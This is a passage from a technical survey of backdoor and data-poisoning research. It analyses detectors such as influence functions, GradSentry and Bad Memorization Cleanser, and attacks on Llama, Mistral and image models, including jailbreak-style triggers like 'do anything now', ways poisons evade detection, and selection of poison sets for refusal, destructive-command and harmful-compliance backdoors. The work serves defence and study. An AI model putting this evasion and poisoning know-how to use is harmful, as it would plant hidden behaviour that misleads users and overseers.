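In the earlier study *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to comply with harmful requests that ended in trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" or "do anything now". They used separate datasets with one, three and five triggers. For each triggered test request, they checked whether the most influential training example had the same trigger.

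| Method | Llama-2: 1 trigger | 3 triggers | 5 triggers | Mistral: 1 trigger | 3 triggers | 5 triggers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dot product of gradients | 72.0% | 32.7% | 42.6% | 82.0% | 39.0% | 20.0% |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 72.0% | 37.0% | 42.6% | 82.0% | 39.0% | 20.0% |
| Influence function (DataInf) | 73.0% | 52.0% | 26.0% | 79.0% | 31.0% | 16.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |

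All three gradient methods did worse with several triggers, while representation similarity stayed close to perfect. But the task also became harder, because any poison counts as a correct match when there is one trigger, while a poison with one of the other four triggers counts as a miss when there are five. A method that picked only poisons, but at random among five equally common triggers, would be right 20% of the time. The low figures therefore do not show that the gradient methods picked clean examples instead of poisons.

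The test also assumes that poisons with the same trigger are the most influential, and the researchers did not check this by retraining. All the triggers led to compliance with harmful requests, so a poison with "sudo mode" might have helped the model comply in response to "do anything now". In that case, some of the results counted as errors would be correct.

A related test without triggers used a simpler criterion, counting any harmful example as a correct match. The researchers mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of benign ones and looked for the source of a harmful answer. When half of the data was harmful, every method ranked a harmful example first at least 82% of the time. When about 8% was harmful, representation similarity still did so at least 96% of the time, but the gradient methods did so only 0.1% to 21.2% of the time and otherwise ranked a benign example first.

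The study offers three explanations. The first is that practical influence functions barely use the Hessian. To make the matrix $H$ invertible, researchers add a small constant $\lambda$ along its diagonal, a step called damping. In models with very many parameters, $H$ is close to zero in most directions, so that

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The influence function then reduces to a dot product of gradients, multiplied by a constant. The nearly identical results of LiSSA and the plain dot product fit this explanation well.

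If it is right, influence functions on such models also lose the part that lowers an example's score when many similar examples have gradients in the same direction. Self-influence would again be the squared gradient length, with the weaknesses it showed on the science questions.

The second explanation is that fine-tuning may not reach a minimum, which makes the gradients unreliable. The third is that the size of a parameter change is a poor predictor of its effect. Llama-2's parameters moved the same distance (0.13) from the original model whether it was fine-tuned on benign or harmful examples, but the benign version complied with harmful requests 0.5% of the time and the harmful version 91% of the time. This objection applies more directly to gradient length, which measures only size, than to cross-influence, which also depends on the direction of the change.

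Representation similarity did much better here than in the science-question test, probably because the datasets differed. The poisons in the 2024 study paired harmful requests with a distinctive suffix, and nothing in the published description suggests that the training data also included decoys with the same suffix and a harmless answer. In the 2026 study, such decoys made up a tenth of the training data.

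### The shape of a gradient

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also computes one gradient per training example, but looks at how many different directions the gradient is spread over and ignores its length. Unlike most of the methods so far, it scores the data before fine-tuning starts.

The tests use the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns an internal representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This gradient is a matrix, and any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. If one singular value is much larger than the rest, its pattern accounts for most of the matrix.

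1. For each training example, GradSentry computes the output-layer gradient and keeps an eighth of its rows and an eighth of its columns to save time.
2. It finds the 16 largest singular values, $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{16}$, and divides each by their sum to get shares $p_1,\dots,p_{16}$.
3. It computes the spectral entropy,

$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j,$$

which is 0 if one pattern accounts for everything and 1 if all 16 are equally strong.

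4. It plots the distribution of entropies over the dataset, places a threshold in the dip between the low and high peaks, and removes every example above it. If there is no clear dip, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

Multiplying a gradient by 1,000 multiplies every singular value by 1,000 and leaves their shares unchanged. A small error therefore doesn't lower the score if it shrinks all the patterns in the gradient equally.

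The researchers tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, several words in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. With 10% of the data poisoned, it found every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 0%. The precision figures below are derived from the reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

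| Dataset | Poisons found | Precision | Clean examples kept when there were no poisons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebQA | 100% | 54–58% | 89.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 99.6–99.8% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99.2–99.4% | 99.9% |
| NQ | 100% | 95–95% | 99.4% |

On WebQA, GradSentry removed 250 to 300 clean examples along with about 340 poisons. GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters examples by their gradients, was more precise on that dataset but missed 35 to 39 poisons. The attack's success rate after GraCeFul's filtering was also 0%, so the missed poisons were too few to install the backdoor. GradSentry's advantage was clearer at extreme poisoning rates. It found every poison at rates from 1% to 90%, whereas the clustering methods did badly when poisons were very rare or in the majority.

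### What GradSentry may be detecting

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a poison has a more dispersed gradient because it must teach two things at once, the ordinary task and the link from trigger to target. Their own formula for the gradient suggests a simpler explanation. For the output layer, it is a sum with one term per token:

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_{t}(p_t-e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top},$$

where $p_t$ is the model's predicted distribution at position $t$, $e_{y_t}$ marks the correct token, and $h_t$ is the internal representation. Each term adds at most one pattern, so a gradient from $r$ tokens has at most $r$ non-zero singular values, and its entropy cannot exceed $\log r/\log 16$.

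If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a two-token answer cannot score above 0.25 and an eight-token answer cannot score above 0.75. The best thresholds on FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ were all between 0.749 and 0.759. Answers to such questions are often a name or a date. In all four attacks, the poisoned output added the same request to click on a malicious link, which takes well over eight tokens. GradSentry may therefore have separated long answers from short ones, regardless of the trigger.

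This is only an inference from the formula, since length sets only an upper limit on the entropy. A clean dataset with long answers would test it, as would a backdoor that changes a single token. The poisons in the science-question experiment had the same form as the clean answers except for the final letter, so there is little reason to expect their gradients to be more dispersed.

The adaptive test does not rule out the length explanation either. The attacker knew how GradSentry worked and tried to make the poisons' gradients look more ordinary. Each poisoned question began with extra sentences relevant to the task, and each poisoned answer included the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious text. GradSentry still found every poison on all four datasets. But the poisoned answers were still long, because the attacker kept the long malicious text and added part of the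 correct answer to it.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could choose poisons to minimize the entropy directly. They expect this to be hard because text is made of discrete tokens and because shrinking the malicious gradient would not change its shape. An attacker might evade the method more easily by using a shorter target output.

GradSentry's scores also have no direct connection to memorization. The model has not yet trained on any of the examples, so each gradient reflects the update that one example would cause on its own. It cannot show whether the other poisoned examples would make that example redundant.

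### Memorizing an element

Bad Memorization Cleanser, the text defence by Wang and colleagues, searches for the trigger instead of scoring examples. Its definition of memorization applies to parts of a text, called elements. Wang and colleagues take a sentence's syntax tree, which shows how its words combine into phrases and clauses, and attach the actual words to it. An element is any part of this tree, such as a word, a phrase or a grammatical structure. They also treat writing style as an element, since it combines word choice and structure.

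The duplication frequency of an element $e$ is the share of training examples that contain it:

$$Q(e)=\frac{N_e}{|D|},$$

where $N_e$ is the number of such examples and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. Now take texts $x$ that do not contain $e$ and that the model $M$ does not already assign to the label $t$. The model has $\beta$-memorization of the element for that label if adding $e$ to such texts, written $x\oplus e$, produces the label with probability at least $\beta$:

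$$\Pr\left[M(x\oplus e)=t\right]\ge\beta.$$

Suppose adding the meaningless word "tq" to negative film reviews makes a model classify 97% of them as positive. In that case, the model memorizes "tq" for the label "positive" with $\beta=0.97$.

Wang and colleagues present a theorem that gives an upper bound on the expected loss on new texts containing the trigger, with the attacker's label as the correct answer. This bound falls as the trigger's duplication frequency rises. They conclude that successful backdoors need duplicated elements.

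The theorem cannot show that an attack with a rare trigger will fail, because a high upper bound on the loss allows a high loss but does not guarantee one. One-poison attacks on image classifiers show that a backdoor does not always need repetition, at least outside text. The theorem also cannot show whether the number of poisons or their share of the training set matters, because the two rise together when the set's size is fixed.

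Their experiments do suggest that repetition makes a trigger more effective. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, a rare-word trigger worked 89.5% of the time when it appeared in 0.85% of the training examples, 95.0% at 1%, and 100% at 5%.

### From repeated elements to triggers

Repetition alone is a poor sign of a trigger, since "the" and "is" are repeated far more often than any poison. The defence therefore tests what each common element does to the model:

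1. It trains a model on the whole dataset, including any poisons.
2. It counts words, phrases, clauses, sentences, grammatical structures and styles, and keeps those that appear in more than 0.5% of the examples.
3. For each of these candidates, it sets aside the examples that contain the candidate and adds the candidate to all the others. Words and sentences go in at a random position. For grammatical structures and styles, other language models rewrite the text.
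4. It tries every label as the possible target and records the highest simulated attack success rate. If this is at least 85%, it treats the candidate as a trigger and deletes every example that contains it.
5. It trains a new model on the remaining data.

The frequency cut-off keeps the search manageable. It reduced the number of words to test from 15,104 to 368 in SST-2 and from 167,389 to 842 in AG's News, a dataset of news articles.

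The researchers tested the defence on BERT, a small language model, with three datasets and four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence, a grammatical structure and a writing style. The defence reduced average attack success from 93.4% to 11.2%, while accuracy on clean texts fell from 92.7% to 91.9%. Models trained with all the poisons removed did about as well, so most of the remaining 11% probably reflects ordinary mistakes on altered texts. Changing the frequency cut-off to 0.25% or 1%, or the success threshold to 80% or 90%, made little difference in tests with a rare-word trigger.

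Both thresholds can miss attacks. The search would miss any trigger that appears in fewer than 0.5% of the examples. This matters most in large datasets. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, for example, the backdoor worked even though the poisoned samples made up far less than 0.5% of the data.

A conditional trigger could also fail the second test. In Li and colleagues' science-question experiment, the trigger changed the answer on about 81% of questions from the Review Set but had little effect on those from the Practice Set. The clean questions were split evenly between the two sets, so adding the trigger to all of them would change roughly 40% of the answers, far short of 85%, even though the model had learned the attacker's rule well.

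### Another name for a rule?

Element-wise memorization is defined much like a learned trigger rule. The definition describes what happens when the element is added to texts that did not have it, and does not involve removing a training example. If we average over such texts, the largest possible $\beta$ is almost the same as the attack success rate. The main difference is that the attack success rate excludes texts whose true label is the target, while $\beta$ excludes texts that the model already assigns to the target.

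For dirty-label poisons, one kind of memorization therefore increases as the other decreases. If the model fits all the poisons, their average memorization score in Feldman and Zhang's sense is about $1-\beta$, by the relation derived earlier. If the model learns "tq" as a reliable rule, $\beta$ might be 0.99 and the average score 0.01, whereas if it stores the poisons as separate exceptions, $\beta$ should be close to zero and the average score close to 1.

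Wang and colleagues compare repeated elements to repeated training texts, which earlier work had found easier to extract from language models. The comparison holds if memorization means that a model reliably reproduces something. It does not hold for leave-one-out scores, because repetition lowers them, as it did for the near-duplicate records that Meeus and colleagues studied.

The word "memorization" is still reasonable in one respect. Nothing in ordinary English connects "tq" with a positive review, so the model has to store an association it could not have learned from the clean data. But it needs to store that association only once for all the poisoned samples.

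## Attacks whose poisons score as typical, and scores that can be manipulated

An attacker can make poisons score like typical examples by planting enough of them, as in the saturated backdoor on CIFAR-10. Poisons can also look typical because their labels are correct, or because the trigger, such as a hat, already occurs in ordinary data.

### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures leaned towards "cat" whenever a picture from another class contained a hat. Someone inspecting the training data would see only correctly labeled cats, some in hats. The memorization scores of these pictures should also be low, like those of other clean-label poisons with ordinary content.

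Their other example needs no poisons. ImageNet models learn to recognize tennis balls from unaltered pictures, so an attacker can paste a ball into a picture of something else and change the prediction to "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite a finding by Yingqi Liu and colleagues that adding antlers to other CIFAR-10 images makes "deer" a more likely prediction. Neither case has planted examples to detect with a score, and removing the pictures responsible would mean removing much of the class.

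They conclude that no detector can separate triggers from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. They give examples but no proof, since their theorems concern their own detector. But a simple version of the argument is hard to dispute. If an attacker produces a training set that could just as well have arisen by accident, any method that looks only at the training set must give the same answer whether or not there was an attack.

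Khaddaj and colleagues go through the assumptions behind existing defences and describe how each can fail:

- Some defences assume that poisons form a separate group in the model's internal representations. Attackers who know this have designed poisons that do not.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which a hat need not satisfy.
- Inverse Self-Paced Learning assumes that poisons do not help the model classify clean data, but clean-label poisons can help.
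- A defence by Levine and Feizi guarantees that no attack below a certain size will succeed. It needs every feature that the model relies on to appear in more training examples than the attacker can alter. Real datasets contain many useful features that appear only in a few examples, so the guarantee covers only small attacks if the model is to stay accurate.

A detector based on memorization scores assumes that the rest of the training set does not predict a poison's label. This assumption fails when the poison is a correctly labeled image of a cat in a hat, because the other cat images predict the label "cat".

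### What a defender can still do

The argument applies only to what someone can infer from the training set alone. Defenders usually know more. They may know who supplied each image, or have a small set of images they trust. With 1,024 trusted images, Tsipras and colleagues could pick out some dirty-label poisons because their labels were wrong according to a clean classifier. This requires the mild assumption that the trusted images are clean and similar to the rest. The argument is therefore much stronger for clean-label poisons with a natural trigger than for a dirty-label poison such as a stop sign that has a yellow square on it and is labelled "speed limit".

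A defender may also not need to know whether an attacker was involved. A classifier that predicts "cat" whenever a picture contains a hat is faulty whether it learned the association from an attacker or from a website with many photos of cats in hats. Adding hats to test pictures would reveal the problem in both cases, much as Wang and colleagues' text defence adds common words to reviews and checks whether the predictions change. But someone still has to think of testing hats and know that hats are irrelevant to the answer. The tennis ball is harder to deal with because the model is supposed to respond to it.

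Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, but this does not settle these cases either. Their example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, because each additional picture of the breed quickly improves accuracy on it. By this measure, a legitimate rare breed can look like a backdoor. They tested their detector on small artificial triggers, such as a black pixel or a black square, so its good results do not show how it would handle triggers such as hats.

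### Must a clean-label poison be unusual?

Tsipras and colleagues had to make correctly labelled pictures harder to recognize before a small number of them could install a backdoor. If clean-label poisons work only when their content is unusual, a score that measures how unusual an example is might help a defender find them.

But a picture that is hard to recognize does not always make a good poison. Tsipras and colleagues added random noise to pictures of dogs before adding the trigger. A little noise made the backdoor more effective, but a lot made it less effective. They suggest that a very noisy picture has so little content left that the model learns to follow the trigger only when the picture contains nothing else useful, so the other content in an ordinary test image outweighs the trigger. Pictures altered to resemble the wrong class worked better, presumably because the model learns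 from them to follow the trigger despite competing evidence.

An attacker can also look for pictures that are already unusual. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, consider an attacker who supplies the pictures for one class and knows nothing about the model or the other classes. They used a public pretrained network to find the pictures that differ most from others in their class, and compared them with random pictures from that class. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The target class has 5,000 training images, and all labels stayed correct.

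| Trigger | 250 random poisons | 250 unusual poisons | 1,000 random poisons | 1,000 unusual poisons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch | 30.8% | 90.0% | 78.3% | 99.3% |
| Blended image | 28.9% | 47.7% | 44.3% | 67.8% |
| Wave pattern | 50.3% | 81.7% | 78.5% | 90.5% |

For every trigger, 250 unusual pictures worked better than 1,000 random ones. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding that poisons the network often forgets contribute most to a dirty-label backdoor.

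But the random columns show that a clean-label poison need not be unusual. A thousand ordinary pictures with a patch gave the attacker control of more than three quarters of the test images. In a different network, VGG-19, 250 random pictures with the patch gave 63.2% success. Unaltered pictures were much less effective for Tsipras and colleagues, even with 1,250 poisons. The two teams used different networks and training methods, so the number of ordinary pictures an attacker needs evidently varies a lot.

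At the extreme, Tsipras and colleagues put the trigger on every picture in the target class. The model relied on the trigger so heavily that it misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent. In such a dataset, a picture of the target class would be unusual if it lacked the trigger.

### Unusual content with an ordinary score

Even when the attacker chooses unusual pictures, their memorization scores may not reveal them, because the trigger can make the pictures look more typical. Suppose models classify an odd photograph of a bird correctly in 30% of training runs without it and in nearly all runs with it, so its score is about 0.7. The attacker then adds a trigger to this photograph and to 249 others, and the backdoor works on 90% of test images from other classes. A model that has not trained on the photograph can now use the trigger to predict "bird", and it should do so at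 least as often as for a truck picture with the trigger. The photograph's score should therefore drop to 0.1 or less.

This is only a prediction, because Nguyen and colleagues did not measure memorization scores. It agrees with the results of Tsipras and colleagues, whose altered pictures had low training loss only when the trigger was present.

A defender might do better with a score that does not depend on the poisoned model. The defender can also use the pretrained network that the attacker uses to find unusual pictures. If the trigger hardly changes the network's features, the 250 poisons would all be among the most unusual 5% of their class. Flagging the most unusual 5% of each class in CIFAR-10 would then catch every poison, along with 2,250 clean images. One flagged image in ten would be a poison, compared with one in 200 in the whole dataset. But the flagged clean images would be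 the rare, legitimate examples that Feldman and Zhang found useful for accuracy on similar test images.

Poisons could have higher memorization scores than an attack's reported success rate suggests if the trigger is fainter in training than in use. Tsipras and colleagues trained on barely visible triggers, then tested with both the faint trigger and a fully visible one. Whenever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the visible one worked almost every time. Each poison carries only the faint trigger, so a model trained without that poison may have trouble predicting its label, even if the attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time with the visible trigger.

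### Influential examples and effective sets

Even if poisons look ordinary, a defender might hope to use influence scores to find the most damaging ones. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea from the attacker's side in *Pick Your Poison*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with one of three backdoors, which made the model refuse harmless requests, output a destructive command, or agree to harmful requests. For each backdoor, they varied only which examples they poisoned, keeping the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisons fixed. Across these experiments, attack success ranged from 3% to 80%.

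They then tested whether influence scores could identify the strong sets in advance. They used cross-influence scores, which estimate how much each candidate poison would lower the loss on triggered test prompts. For each method, they tried the ten sets with the highest total scores and kept the best. The table compares the results with the average random set in their smaller experiments, which used four, five and two poisons.

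| Selection | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random sets, average | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| Dot product of gradients | 19% | 58% | 0% |
| Cosine of gradients | 25% | 32% | 12% |
| Influence functions | 38% | 52% | 0% |
| TRAK | 37% | 57% | 0% |
| TRAK with representation similarity | 42% | 47% | 31% |

The scores clearly helped with the refusal backdoor, and most of them helped with the command backdoor. With the compliance backdoor, three of the five methods found no working set in their ten attempts, although random sets worked 28% of the time on average.

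The comparison also favors the influence methods, because it sets the best of ten attempts against an average. When Muhamed and colleagues gave the last method in the table and random selection 1,500 attempts each, both averaged 56% across the three backdoors. With the same number of attempts, a model that learned from earlier trials to predict the effect of whole sets averaged 77%.

Part of the problem is that the scores were poor estimates of each example's effect on its own. The researchers fine-tuned the model with each candidate in turn as the only poison and compared the results with TRAK's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for command and −0.17 for compliance. For compliance, only three of TRAK's top 100 candidates were among the true top 100 out of 800, compared with about 12 expected from a random ranking.

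Even perfect scores for single examples would not have been enough to find the best set, because the examples' effects are not additive. Building a refusal set by adding the best example at each step gave an attack success of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that were best individually reached only 49% together. Muhamed and colleagues prove that a set chosen by individual effects can fall arbitrarily far short of the best set if the effects are unbounded. Suppose that examples A and B each add 3 points alone and 6 together, while C and D each add 2 points alone but 30 together. Ranking the examples individually would select A and B, even though C and D have a larger effect together.

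Four copies of the best single example produced no backdoor. Such copies would have low memorization scores, like the near-duplicate records that Meeus and colleagues studied, even though the model had evidently learned no general rule. The best refusal set covered several unrelated topics, from astronomy to literature, which may have helped the model learn to respond to the trigger regardless of topic.

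These results are discouraging for defenders, but the evidence is indirect. Muhamed and colleagues ranked possible poisons against one another, whereas a defender has to separate actual poisons from clean data. A score that ranks poisons badly could still separate them well from clean data, as TracIn did on the science questions when Li and colleagues scored the attacker's answer.

### Harm from unaltered examples

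Examples that nobody planted can also have high scores. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed examples with harmful content from Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of instructions and answers, and computed self-influence for the rest. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, on 100 examples with high scores.

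When Guan and colleagues first selected examples by plain self-influence, over 90% of the highest-scoring examples had extremely short answers. Random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens also damaged the model's safety training, probably because that training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. But the resulting model gave very short answers to everything, which made it less useful and limited the harm it could do. They therefore adjusted the score so that it no longer favoured short answers.

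GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The original model averaged 1.18.

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 examples with high adjusted self-influence | 3.47 | 3.71 |

Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples gave 3.55, so the selected harmless examples did about as much damage. An earlier method, which picks examples that resemble known harmful ones and differ from known safe ones, did about as well (3.52 and 3.40). Unlike that method, self-influence needs no harmful examples to start from.

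A self-influence filter would presumably remove many of these examples, so in this experiment the score did predict harm, even though none of the examples were poisons. They had no trigger, their content was harmless, and the attacker only chose which ones to use. The harm also depended on the rest of the training data. Training on the whole datasets, which included the same 100 examples, raised the harmfulness rating only a little. A score calculated for each example separately cannot show this difference.

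The bias toward short answers also affects backdoor detection. When a language model's loss is averaged over an answer's tokens, the gradients from different tokens partly cancel, so long answers tend to have shorter gradients. This may be another reason why gradient length failed on the science questions, where a single wrong letter followed a correct explanation. GradSentry may have the opposite bias, since its measure can reach high values only for longer answers. When answers differ greatly in length, these scores may therefore reflect length more than poisoning.

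### Raising a memorization score

*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* considers markets in which sellers of training data earn more for examples with higher memorization scores, which gives them a financial reason to manipulate the scores. The attack applies a mathematical distortion to an image and leaves its label unchanged, and the seller does not need to know the buyer's model. The table shows how much the distortion raised the average memorization score of the altered images in VGG-11 networks. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

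| Altered images | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | +0.62 | +0.58 | +0.43 |
| 100 | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.23 |
| 1,000 | +0.20 | +0.13 | +0.09 |

Unaltered images had average scores of 0.01, 0.08 and 0.23. With ten altered images, the average on CIFAR-10 rose to about 0.66, and test accuracy did not fall significantly.

The drop down each column may be the most useful result for understanding backdoors. All the altered images had the same kind of distortion, so a network that trains on many of them can probably learn to classify distorted images in general. Leaving one out then makes less difference. The learned-rule account predicts this pattern for poisons, and here the researchers measured it with Feldman and Zhang's own score. The comparison with backdoors is only an analogy, because the altered images belonged to different classes and no trigger was linked to one target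 label.

The estimates are also rough, since each came from only 100 networks. When the researchers replaced images with pictures from a different but related dataset and kept the old labels, the scores rose by at most 0.08, which is hard to explain. If the old labels do not match the new pictures, a network can fit these pictures only by memorizing them, so the scores should be high. Perhaps the networks did not fit them.

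Substitutes for the memorization score that need less compute did not all change in the same direction as the number of altered images grew. In ResNet-18 networks trained on MNIST, going from 10 to 100 altered images reduced the rise in memorization scores from 0.51 to 0.36 and the rise in input curvature from 0.20 to 0.14. But the rise in a measure based on the network's confidence during training grew from 0.67 to 0.85. Only the directions of these changes are comparable, because the measures have different scales. The difference suggests that a record of how the network learns an example can stay unusual after the example has become easier to predict from others like it.

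Inflated scores would cause more false alarms in a search for poisons. Harmless altered images could fill the top of a ranking and push real poisons further down, although the paper did not test this. It also presents a theoretical argument that if a model is accurate enough, some new examples will always receive high scores. If so, better training would not remove the problem.

The paper's attack only raises scores and plants no backdoor. The attackers who tried to evade GAS and GradSentry did plant poisons, but they targeted other measures. These experiments therefore don't show how far an attacker could deliberately lower memorization scores.

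Because of how the score is defined, an attacker can lower the high score of a lone dirty-label poison only by making its label predictable from the rest of the data, either by adding companion samples or by using content that matches the label. Companion samples leave a different trace, which Khaddaj and colleagues' detector looks for. Matching content leaves less to detect, but the attacker then usually needs more poisons or more unusual ones.
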